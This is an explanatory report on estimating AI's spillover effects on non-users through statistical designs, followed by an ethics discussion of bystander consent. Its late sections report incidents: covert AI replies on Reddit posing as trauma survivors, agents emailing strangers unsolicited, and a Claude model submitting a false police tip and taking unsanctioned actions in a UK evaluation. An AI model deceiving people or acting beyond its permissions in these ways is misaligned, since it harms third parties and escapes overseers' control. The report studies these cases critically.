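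Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With people, researchers compare two lists. Suppose a helpline knows of 400 people depicted in sexualised fakes, the police know of 300, and 60 names are on both lists. The helpline has found 60 of the 300 people known to the police, or 20%. If it has found the same share of all victims, the total is

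400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000.

The two lists contain 640 different people, so about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 victims are on neither. The 95% range for that total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400, accounting only for chance.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same population over the same period, that researchers can match names correctly, and that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. The last assumption often fails. The estimate comes out too low if the police refer victims to the helpline, which increases the overlap, and too high if victims who get help from one organisation don't contact the other, which reduces it. Matching errors can be just as serious. If 20 of the 60 people gave the helpline a false name, researchers would find only 40 matches and estimate 3,000 victims.

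Stigma and ignorance cause a different error. Victims who are too ashamed to tell anyone, or who don't know that the image exists, have almost no chance of being on either list. The overlap contains no information about them, so the estimate of 2,000 covers only victims who might come forward. Lists that start from images could include people who don't know, for example if two teams independently collected fakes and identified the people in them. But identifying them could expose them to further harm.

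### Counting hidden victims through people who know them

The *network scale-up method* estimates the number of victims without requiring them to come forward. Researchers ask a random sample of the public how many victims they know, then divide the total by the number of people the respondents know altogether. Suppose 1,000 adults know an average of 300 people each and report 150 victims between them. That is 150 out of 300,000, or 0.05%, which would suggest 25,000 victims in a country of 50 million adults.

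Few people can say how many people they know, so researchers usually estimate the number from groups of known size. If nurses make up 1% of the population and someone knows three nurses, that person probably knows about 300 people.

The method assumes that victims have about as many acquaintances as other people, that respondents are as likely to know a victim as to know anyone else, and that respondents who know a victim also know what happened. A survey of adults could easily miss a wave of fakes in schools, because many adults know few teenagers.

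Stigma may lead victims to hide the abuse from their friends. If only one in five of a victim's acquaintances knows about it, the true number in the example is 125,000. Researchers can ask known victims how many people they have told and adjust for the answer, but victims who talk to researchers have probably told more people than most victims have. Respondents may also keep a friend's secret or repeat a false rumour.

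Acquaintances can't report a fake they have never heard of, but they may know about one that the person shown does not. For example, a classmate may have seen the image in a group chat and could report it without naming anyone. Capture-recapture with lists of complainants can't count people who don't know they were depicted.

### Which method suits whom

The most promising way to measure *readers'* exposure is to run an AI detector on viewing histories they donate and correct for the detector's errors. Researchers can then ask readers about the content to learn what they noticed, and about AI to learn what they recognised as AI-generated. Asking only about AI would not distinguish people who saw no AI content from people who saw it but didn't recognise it.

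To identify *recipients*, it is better to start with the sender. A company's record of the messages it sent with an AI tool can identify both the messages and the people who got them, as can the mail log of Tenner, the agent that emailed Schneier. Detectors are less useful because the one in Visokay and colleagues' study needs at least 50 words, and many messages are shorter. When the sender won't cooperate, recipients could donate messages from their inboxes, though these also contain the words of people who never agreed to share them.

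For *described people*, platforms can use their logs to count how many other people saw a known output. Capture-recapture suits cases where victims complain to two organisations that don't refer them to each other, and network scale-up suits fakes that circulate among people who know the victim. Neither method would count a person whose image only its maker has seen, though the AI company might find that person in its records.

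## Estimating effects that pass from users to others

Even after identifying everyone who read the landlord's letter, an evaluator has to compare what happened to them with what would have happened without the chatbot to find its effect. The tenant, for example, may have spent an hour worrying about the letter and writing a reply, but might have spent just as long on a letter the landlord wrote without help.

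Statisticians call these two possibilities *potential outcomes*. Let *Y*(1) be the hours a person would spend on messages in a week with an AI writing tool, and *Y*(0) the hours without it. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but only one of the two can happen. A randomised trial gets around this by assigning the tool at random. The two groups should then be alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

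The calculation assumes that one person's treatment does not change anyone else's outcome. If **z** is the full list of who has the tool and *zᵢ* is person *i*'s own entry in it, the assumption is that

*Yᵢ*(**z**) = *Yᵢ*(*zᵢ*).

If one person's use of the tool can affect others, each person has a potential outcome for every possible combination of who gets the tool. In an office of 20 people, each person then has more than a million potential outcomes instead of two.

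A spillover effect breaks this assumption by definition. If half an office gets the tool and starts sending longer messages, the other half has more to read, so their work no longer shows what the office would be like without AI. If the extra reading takes them an hour a week, the tool will appear to save its users an hour a week, even if it saves them nothing. If the tool instead makes messages clearer and saves time for everyone who reads them, the trial will underestimate the tool's benefit.

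One common response is to keep the treated group small. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports field experiments in online retail, acknowledges that treating one customer might affect others, but estimates that treated customers were only a small fraction of the platform's users. A small treated group limits how much the treatment affects the comparison group, but it also means the experiments can't show how non-users would fare if most people had the tool.

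### The two-stage experiment

Hudgens and Halloran (2008) set out a design that measures the spillover instead of avoiding it. They had vaccines in mind, which can protect people who never receive them. Researchers divide a population into groups that have little contact with each other, such as offices or villages. They randomly give each group a high or low *saturation*, the share of its members who will get the treatment. Then they randomly choose which members get it and measure the outcome for everybody. According to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026), researchers have used saturation designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers, job placement assistance and loans.

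Let *Ȳ*(1, *a*) be the average outcome for users in groups with saturation *a*, and *Ȳ*(0, *a*) the average for non-users in the same groups. The average for everyone is

*Ȳ*(*a*) = *a* × *Ȳ*(1, *a*) + (1 − *a*) × *Ȳ*(0, *a*).

The design can then estimate three effects:

- *Direct effect* at saturation *a*: *Ȳ*(1, *a*) − *Ȳ*(0, *a*), the difference between users and non-users in the same groups.
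- *Spillover effect* of raising saturation from *a* to *b*: *Ȳ*(0, *b*) − *Ȳ*(0, *a*), the change for people who have no tool in either case.
- *Overall effect* of the same rise: *Ȳ*(*b*) − *Ȳ*(*a*), the change in the average for everyone.

In this invented example, a company gives an AI writing tool to 20% of staff in some offices and 80% in others. The figures are hours spent reading and writing messages each week.

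| Saturation | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.28 |

Raising saturation from 20% to 80% adds 1.2 hours a week to the time non-users spend and raises the average for everyone by 0.28 hours. An ordinary trial in either kind of office would still make the tool look like a success, because users spend 1.0 hours less than non-users at 20% saturation and 1.4 hours less at 80%.

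The average rises because most of the gain from getting the tool disappears once colleagues have it too. The 60% of staff who gain the tool when its share of users goes from 20% to 80% save only 0.2 hours each (5.2 to 5.0). The 20% who already had it lose 0.8 hours, since they also get more messages, and the 20% who never get it lose 1.2. The average therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 hours. Getting the tool would now save a non-user 1.4 hours instead of 1.0, so it becomes more attractive to anyone without it. Demand would grow while the average employee lost time, which would mislead a company that judged the tool by how many people asked for it.

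The company should also leave some offices with no tool at all, because neither row of the table shows what happens without AI. If staff in those offices averaged 4.9 hours, users at 20% saturation would be saving 0.7 hours, not 1.0. At 80% saturation, even users would be slightly worse off than if nobody had the tool.

Unlike most methods for measuring exposure, the design can detect effects on non-users who don't remember an AI output, recognise it or even know that it exists. If false statements in AI-written references cause people to lose jobs, more people will lose jobs in the high-saturation groups, whether or not they ever learn why.

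### What can go wrong in practice

The groups have to be separate enough that use in one doesn't affect people in another, which statisticians call *partial interference*. In *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, researchers randomly assigned each cluster of villages a dosage, meaning the share of households to treat, and then randomly chose the households. They assumed that effects could pass between households in a village but not between villages, and that the share of treated households mattered but not which households those were. The second assumption would be doubtful for landlords, since one may write to two tenants and another to two hundred.

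The number of groups usually limits precision more than the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a spillover effect of size *Δ*, an experiment needs about 15.7 × (*σ*/*Δ*)² groups at each saturation, where *σ* is the standard deviation of non-users' average outcomes across groups with the same saturation. If *σ* is one hour, the invented spillover of 1.2 hours would require 11 offices at each saturation, while a spillover of 0.3 hours would require about 175. High saturation also leaves few non-users to measure, since an office of 20 people has only four non-users at 80% saturation.

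Hidden use is a particular problem with AI because employees without the company's tool can open a chatbot on their phones. The intended gap between 20% and 80% use may then be a gap between 60% and 90%, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of moving from low to high use.

The average spillover can also be zero when some people gain and others lose. The tool might save time for a colleague who struggles with English and waste it for one who gets twice as many messages. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) develops tests of whether saturation affects any untreated person, and a test of whether every individual spillover stays below a limit chosen in advance. An evaluator could use the latter to check a company's assurance that no non-user loses more than, say, half an hour a week.

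### A chatbot for hospital patients

The closest real example involving generative AI comes from a public hospital in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly divided 179 doctors into two groups for a month. In one group of 117 doctors, half the patients who booked online were offered a chatbot before the visit. The other 62 doctors saw no patients who had been offered it. The hospital serves a mostly rural population with little experience of digital technology, which reduced the problem of hidden use.

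The offer reduced patients' chance of receiving a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of about 87%, and raised their chance of receiving a diagnostic test by 2.7 points. These changes matched the chatbot's advice, which was cautious about medicines and readily recommended tests.

To look for a spillover, the researchers compared prescriptions for patients without the chatbot across the two groups of doctors. If meeting well-prepared patients had taught doctors to prescribe less, all their patients should have received fewer prescriptions. The researchers found no significant difference. Doctors worked in separate rooms, so the second group is unlikely to have learned to prescribe less from the first.

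This is good evidence against a large spillover at the very low level of use in the experiment. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so it played a part in 998 of 11,666 visits to the 117 doctors, or about 9%. The experiment also left out the roughly one-third of the hospital's outpatients who walked in without an online appointment. If those patients were spread evenly across doctors, a doctor met a chatbot user in about one visit in 17. Doctors might respond differently if most of their patients arrived with AI advice, and only an experiment with higher saturation could test that.

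The doctors were non-users too, since their patients decided whether to consult the chatbot. In a survey after the experiment, 36.7% of doctors with chatbot users among their patients described communication as very smooth, compared with 30.6% of the others. The doctors with chatbot users also rated their patients as less likely to follow advice. These differences are uncertain because the survey received only 171 replies, but it is a rare attempt to measure how an AI-assisted conversation affects the person who didn't use the AI. Nobody had told the doctors about the experiment, which prevented expectations about it from influencing their answers but also raises the question of consent.

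### When groups are not sealed off

Few social networks divide neatly into offices or villages. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, deal with this by using an *exposure mapping*, a rule that converts the full list of who has the treatment into the kind of exposure each person gets:

*Dᵢ* = *f*(**z**, *θᵢ*),

where *θᵢ* describes person *i*'s connections. A simple rule for the writing tool would sort people by whether they have it and whether at least one of their regular contacts does. Comparing non-users who have such a contact with non-users who don't gives a spillover effect.

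A raw comparison would be misleading, because people with many contacts are more likely to know a user and may get more messages anyway. Since the researchers ran the lottery, they can calculate each person's chance of each exposure and give more weight to people whose exposure was unlikely. If everyone has a 50% chance of getting the tool, a person with two contacts has a 12.5% chance of being a non-user who knows no users, and would count 8 times. A person with ten contacts has a chance of about 0.05% and would count 2,048 times, so a few people with many contacts could dominate the result. Giving the tool to only 10% of people would raise the chance for someone with ten contacts to 31% and reduce their weight to about 3.

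Aronow and Samii applied their method to an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools. Some schools hosted the programme, students at those schools were randomly selected to take part, and the researchers studied how its effects reached other students through friendships.

The method requires a correct mapping, meaning that if two ways of handing out the tool give someone the same exposure, they also give that person the same outcome. A mapping that counts only direct contacts would fail for the landlord's letter, because the tenant can forward it. If a letter takes its recipient an hour, a forwarded copy takes 0.4 hours, and half of the people classed as unexposed get a forwarded copy, the comparison would estimate that a letter takes 0.8 hours and would miss the time spent on forwarded copies.

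Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, calculated the bias from looking at too small a part of a network or using the wrong exposure mapping, and developed estimates that don't need a mapping. They estimate how a person's outcome would change if people at a given distance, such as friends of friends, were more likely to have the treatment while everyone else's chances stayed the same. They applied this method to the Honduras trial, using a map of the villagers' social networks to estimate spillovers from direct contacts and from contacts of contacts. Researchers still have to decide how far effects could travel, but they can choose a generous limit, such as the whole village.

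According to Xu and Forastiere, Sävje (2024) argues that a mapping does not have to capture every route by which influence travels and can simply define the effect a researcher cares about. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what changes when a person's own landlord starts using AI, but not enough for someone who wants the total harm, because the comparison leaves out effects that reach people in other ways.

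An evaluator can also start from the user. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (Fang and Forastiere, 2025) shows how to estimate the effect of one person's treatment on the average outcome of the people around them, and how that effect varies with the treated person's characteristics. This effect is close to the externality *eᵢ* in the landlord's decision. By estimating it, an evaluator could find, for example, that most of the harm comes from a few landlords with many tenants.

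Online platforms often try to divide a connected network into separate groups. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of users. The method groups people who follow, message or share with one another and gives everyone in a cluster the same version of a feature. The paper reports that this greatly reduced spillovers into the comparison group in a test of a sharing feature. But if everyone in a cluster gets an AI tool, the cluster has no non-users left. To measure the effect on non-users, a platform would have to give the tool to only some members of each cluster. It would still miss people who have no account, such as a neighbour described in a user's post.

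### When some of the accounts are AI agents

An average over all accounts on a platform can hide the effect on people if some of the accounts belong to AI agents. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated dating forum of 100 humans and 100 bots. Some accounts saw a post about a happy couple who had met on the platform. The researchers counted how many of four discussions each account liked or replied to. The post raised this number by 0.505 for the humans and lowered it by 0.418 for the bots, so the average effect was 0.043.

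The method estimates the effect on humans without identifying any individual account. It needs an estimate of each account's chance of being human, which a classifier can provide. Researchers then form batches of accounts with different mixes of humans and bots and different amounts of treatment, and work out how the response changes as the share of humans rises. With a fairly good simulated classifier, the estimates were off by 0.037 on average. A better classifier gave less accurate estimates in the final round because the batches varied less.

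The simulation shows that such cancelling can happen, but not that it is common. The researchers had a language model play both the humans and the bots, with instructions that the humans find success stories motivating and the bots find positive posts naive. They also gave their method the correct overall share of humans, which would have to be estimated on a real platform. Still, the problem matters for studies of non-users. If half the "recipients" in a study of AI-written messages are agents that answer instantly, the average time spent replying will be a poor measure of how long people spend.

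### A contaminated comparison group in academic publishing

Most evidence on AI's effects comes from studies without random assignment, where contamination is harder to prevent. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, offer a useful check on how much contamination might matter. They followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They chose 12 words and word stems, such as "delve", that had become much more common since 2021, and classed researchers as AI-assisted if they used these words more often in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They matched each AI-assisted researcher with a similar one whose use of these words had not increased.

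By 2025, the AI-assisted writers were publishing 72% more than the comparison group, relative to the gap in 2022. But someone who doesn't use AI may still publish more because a coauthor who does sends them polished drafts, which would inflate the comparison group's output. The team therefore repeated the analysis without comparison authors who had links to AI-assisted writers.

| Comparison group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
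|---|---|---|---|
| All matched authors | 19% | 42% | 72% |
| No AI-assisted coauthor before ChatGPT | 20% | 47% | 81% |
| No AI-assisted coauthor at any time | 25% | 51% | 88% |

If contamination explained the whole difference in 2025, AI-using coauthors would have raised the comparison group's output by about 9% (1.88 ÷ 1.72 = 1.09), a substantial benefit to people who had not used the tool for their own writing. The same calculation gives 5% for 2023 and 6% for 2024, so the gap grew over time, as expected if AI use was spreading among coauthors.

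Filimonovic and colleagues rightly call this evidence suggestive. Researchers who have never worked with an AI-assisted writer probably have fewer connections in general, which may have slowed their career growth. A stronger test would compare non-users whose coauthors took up AI with equally well-connected non-users whose coauthors did not. Some of the "non-users" may also use AI for coding or data analysis, which cannot be detected from an abstract.

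The check also can't detect harm from competition. Journals have limited space and reviewers have limited time, so extra papers from AI users could crowd out other people's work. If AI raised its users' output by 60% and cut everyone else's by 7%, the study would find the same 72% increase (1.60 ÷ 0.93 = 1.72). Removing coauthors from the comparison group would not help, because researchers compete with strangers too. The 72% therefore measures the gap between the two groups, which could be larger or smaller than the benefit to users.

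### Releases, bans and restrictions

When researchers can't run an experiment, they can sometimes use a change that somebody else made for other reasons. These *natural experiments* rely on an assumption instead of random assignment.

| Event | Comparison | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Places with the tool and places still waiting for it | Both would have changed by the same amount without it, and no effects reach the waiting places |
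| National ban | The country with the ban and similar countries | They would otherwise have changed alike, and the ban really reduced use |
| Sudden restriction of a feature | The periods just before and just after | Nothing else changed at the same time |
| Switching a tool on and off | Periods with and without it | Its effects end when it goes off |

For a staggered release, researchers usually compare changes instead of levels. Suppose non-users' weekly time on messages rises from 5.0 to 5.6 hours in a city that gets a tool, and from 5.1 to 5.3 in a city that is still waiting. The estimated spillover is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 hours. If half of the rise in the waiting city came from AI-written messages sent by people in the first city, the true effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 hours. Companies may also start where they expect the most demand, and rival tools could be spreading fastest there, so part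 of the estimate could reflect those tools. Researchers can check whether the cities were changing at the same rate before the release, as Filimonovic and colleagues did for their two groups of authors, but that can't prove the cities would have kept doing so without it.

In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data-protection authority. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) that used this ban to examine generative AI as an aid to financial analysts. The same design could be used to study message recipients, by comparing how long recipients in Italy and in similar countries spent on messages before, during and after the ban.

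A ban may reduce use much less than it appears to. Filimonovic and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues (2025), who found that geographic restrictions had done little to stop scientists from using ChatGPT. If the share of Italian landlords using it fell only from 20% to 15%, and their tenants saved 0.05 hours a week, the estimated effect would be 0.01 hours a week for each percentage point. The small total would not show that AI hardly matters. Extending the estimate to a fall of 20 points assumes that each point has the same effect.

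The ban is an even weaker test of effects on readers. It stopped some people in Italy from producing AI text, but Italians could still see AI text and images made elsewhere. Four weeks is also too short to reverse slow changes. A tenant who had learned to distrust well-written letters might not start trusting them again during the ban.

The effects of sudden restrictions are hard to estimate because companies often impose them at the height of a scandal, when misuse might have fallen anyway, as may have happened with Grok. Users may also move to another tool, so researchers should measure outcomes for the people affected as well as activity on the restricted service.

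A company can also switch a tool on and off at random times rather than rely on a scandal or a court order. This works for effects that disappear quickly, such as a longer queue at a help desk. It would work badly for the landlord's neighbour, because the damage to the neighbour's reputation would last after the chatbot went offline.

### Harms beyond the reach of these designs

Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples than most experiments can provide. If one non-user in 10,000 loses a job each year because of a false accusation, and wider AI use doubles that rate, a trial would need about 235,000 non-users at each saturation level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole groups rather than individuals would raise the number further. For harms this rare, investigating individual cases is more useful, even though it can't show how often they occur.

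A study can also easily miss people outside its groups. A false statement about a dentist in another city could ruin the dentist without changing any outcome in the offices being studied. To detect this harm, researchers would have to trace the outputs to the people they describe rather than add more offices.

The hardest effects to estimate are those that reach everyone at once, such as a national loss of trust in video. Varying the saturation across offices doesn't help, because people in every office lose trust alike. A staggered release or a ban in one country doesn't help either when the change is worldwide. Surveys repeated over many years could record the decline, but without an unaffected group for comparison, researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

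## When the evaluation itself affects people who did not agree

An experiment that gives some landlords a chatbot also affects their tenants, who receive the letters it writes. The landlords can agree to take part, but the tenants often get no such choice, and neighbours mentioned in the letters may never hear of the study.

### Three cases

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with over 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there and measure whether they changed people's minds. They told neither the members nor the moderators. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 replies. The AI sometimes posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor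 or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. According to the moderators, another model guessed some posters' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts to tailor the replies to them. The researchers did check the replies before posting them, as the software developer Simon Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

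The researchers eventually emailed the moderators, who told the members in April 2025. In the email, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university initially stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then told reporters that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

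Sage, a US non-profit, runs AI Village, in which AI agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals while the public watches. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to an AI Village summary quoted in the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. One email thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and Pike responded publicly with obscenities. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained.

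Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind* reports that Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and admitted that it probably should have done so sooner.

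In the third case, nobody intended to contact anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several occasions on which Claude took actions the company had not wanted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything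 destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Claude's false tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police still objected that such cases involve grieving families, and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government evaluation in which another Claude model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

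Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its 9 October report as minimal. That seems right for the tip, but the company deserves little credit, because the police department's spam filter stopped the message. A detective who received it might have spent hours on it or started asking questions about an innocent person on that street. A company deciding whether an evaluation is safe to run has to consider what could plausibly happen, and a lucky outcome is weak evidence about that.

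### Whom the Common Rule protects

The *Common Rule*, the main US regulation on research with people, defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom a researcher, whether professional or student, does either of two things (quoted in Stanford's *Human Subject*). The first is obtaining information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then using or analysing them. The second is obtaining, using, analysing or generating identifiable private information or samples. An intervention can be a change to the person's surroundings, so a covert reply on a forum could count as one.

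Researchers normally need a subject's informed consent. Under the regulation, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), an ethics committee may waive consent only if the study meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
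- If they use identifiable private information or samples, they could not practicably use them in a form that doesn't identify people.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers give subjects more information afterwards.

The people whose opinions the Zurich team tried to change would count as human subjects, because the researchers interacted with them and recorded the result. A committee might accept that the risk was minimal in a thread about tax policy, since arguing with strangers is ordinary on Reddit. That would be harder to accept in a thread about rape, where a survivor might confide in an AI posing as one. The condition on rights and welfare is also a problem, because members could expect the forum's rule against AI comments to apply to everyone.

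However, most people who read the Zurich replies would not be subjects, because the researchers collected no information about them. Readers who believed the invented survivor's story were exposed to the same falsehood as the person it was addressed to.

Pike and the Philadelphia police fit the definition of a human subject even less well. Sage and Anthropic were studying how AI agents behave, not the people the agents contacted. The detectives would have been subjects if Anthropic had wanted to know how they react to AI-written tips, but it was studying only the model. A false tip would waste just as much of their time in either case. The definition therefore gives evaluators an unfortunate incentive not to find out what happened to the people affected, since doing so could make those people human subjects.

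Something similar happened in computer security before the current generation of AI agents. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, the open-source operating system, to test whether its maintainers would catch them. The university's ethics board determined that this was not human research. The maintainers, who had spent time reviewing the changes, felt that the researchers had experimented on them, and in 2021 a senior maintainer banned contributions from the university.

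Under the Common Rule, committees also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as its effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. This sensibly prevents a committee from blocking a sound study of immigration or drug laws because its members dislike what politicians might do with the results. But if the Zurich results had helped a propagandist write more persuasive replies, the committee would not have been expected to consider the harm to later readers. The exclusion does not cover a study's immediate effects, such as a detective's wasted afternoon, but these are easy to overlook because the rule requires committees to weigh risks to *subjects*.

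The Common Rule probably did not apply to any of the three organisations. It covers research that US federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate, though many American universities apply it more widely. The University of Zurich is Swiss, Sage is a private non-profit and Anthropic is a company. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread between them. The journal that published the results later acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule. A few states are stricter. Maryland, for example, requires everyone who does research on human subjects there to comply with the federal regulations.

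### Bystanders and whole communities

Medical researchers have faced the same gap for longer. In some trials of possible HIV cures, participants stop taking their medicine so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. If it does, a participant may infect a sexual partner who never joined the trial. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman described the general problem in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005). The problem became urgent when scientists proposed infecting volunteers with the Zika virus to test vaccines. In 2017, an expert panel advised the US government not to do this yet, partly because volunteers could pass the virus to sexual partners and it could harm a fetus.

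Researchers can rarely ask every bystander for consent in such trials. A volunteer may not want a partner to know about the trial, and researchers cannot identify everyone a mosquito might bite. They therefore rely mainly on containment, such as keeping infectious volunteers in a clinic or giving their partners drugs that prevent infection. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues also argued in *Science* in 2018 that a study that endangers bystanders must be valuable enough to society to justify the risk.

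Containment would have worked well for AI Village and the Philadelphia tip. Sage could have held outgoing emails until a person approved them, and Anthropic could have given the model copies of webpages with forms that didn't send anything. Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access is a form of containment. The drawback is that a copied website may not behave exactly like a real one, and a model that notices may act differently. That could justify a few carefully supervised tests on live sites whose owners have agreed, but it doesn't justify submitting forms to strangers.

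For experiments on whole communities, the closest guidance is the *Ottawa Statement* (2012), which covers trials that randomise groups such as villages, schools or hospitals. Under this statement, people are research participants if they meet at least one of four conditions:

- They are the intended recipient of an intervention.
- They are the direct target of a change to their surroundings.
- Researchers interact with them to collect data about them.
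- Researchers obtain identifiable private information in order to collect data about them.

This definition covers more people than the Common Rule does, because someone can be a participant even if nobody collects data about them. The people the Zurich team replied to clearly qualify. Other readers might, if the forum itself was the target. Pike may not qualify even under this definition, because the experiment's intervention was arguably the goal Sage gave its agents rather than the email he received. The landlord's neighbour would still not qualify in most studies, since the neighbour is neither the letter's intended recipient nor a source of data.

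The statement also distinguishes permission from consent. If a trial may substantially affect a group's interests, researchers need permission from a gatekeeper with legitimate authority over the group, such as a hospital's director. But the gatekeeper can't consent for its members. A company that lets researchers run a two-stage experiment in its offices has not consented for the employees who will receive the AI-written messages.

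### Why asking changes the answer

Consent is difficult in these studies because non-users' experience often depends on not being warned. Someone who agrees to a study of AI-written messages will look for signs of AI in everything they receive. A consent form that mentions AI could therefore have the same effect as the labels in the label experiments, making the sender of an apology seem less warm even if a person wrote it.

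Asking for consent also changes who takes part. Suppose AI-written messages annoy 40% of recipients, and 20% of those people agree to join the study, compared with 50% of everyone else. Only 21% of the volunteers will be people who find the messages annoying (0.08 ÷ 0.38). The study would make the problem look about half as common as it is, even if every volunteer answered honestly.

Researchers who don't ask for consent expose people to AI output they never chose, which is the same exposure the researchers are trying to evaluate. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias have no doubt that the Zurich experiment was unethical, but as their title suggests, they don't want researchers to give up on experiments.

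Some covert experiments have wide support. To measure racial discrimination, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers who knew about the test would have behaved differently, and each one lost only a few minutes. The Zurich team also argued that its subject was important. But it used its replies to try to change individual people's beliefs, sometimes with an invented trauma, and it could have learned much of what it wanted to know in other ways.

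This dilemma applies much more to the Zurich study than to the other two cases, because an experiment on persuasion may need unsuspecting people. Sage wanted to see what its agents would do, and Anthropic wanted example tasks, so neither needed the recipients to be unsuspecting.

### Ways to study people without repeating the wrong

One option is to ask people for *consent to an unspecified study*. The Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioural experiments that involve deception if the subjects agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose. The Zurich team could have recruited forum members for a six-month study of online discussion and told them some details would remain secret until the end. Volunteers would probably become less watchful after a few weeks. However, anyone can read a public forum, so the team would have needed a private copy of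 it to avoid misleading people who had not volunteered.

Asking for consent in advance suits AI Village well. People could join a list to receive messages from agents, and after the complaints the agents began building a prototype of an opt-in platform. This approach works poorly for a police tip line because, even if a department agreed to receive some false tips, the relatives of a murder victim would not have agreed to detectives losing time on those tips.

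*Community permission* would have helped most in the Zurich case. The moderators could have reviewed the plan, perhaps banned posts from invented survivors, and kept the timing secret so that the results remained useful. They might also have refused, which is a reason to ask them. Their authority is limited, though, because they are volunteers who enforce a forum's rules, and few of its millions of members chose them. Under the Ottawa Statement, even with the moderators' permission, the researchers would still need consent from the people whose minds they tried to change, unless an ethics committee waived that requirement. How much say a community should have over an evaluation's design is a separate question. Community permission was not an option for the well-known programmers whom the AI Village agents emailed, because they did not form a community with moderators who could give it.

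*Debriefing*, or telling people afterwards, can correct a false belief, but only if it reaches the people who hold it. The Zurich team told the moderators after it had finished posting, and a member who read one of the replies in December and then left the forum may never have seen the announcement. Debriefing would not have helped Pike, who knew that an AI had written to him and was angry that it had. Willison argues that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful. Some recipients may disagree, but telling people that a message came from an AI doesn't let them decline it.

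The police case shows how much debriefing depends on monitoring. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, by the police department's dates. (Anthropic dates the notification a day later.) A faster legal team would have made little difference if nobody was checking what the model had submitted. If a detective had acted on the tip, the correction would have arrived almost three months too late.

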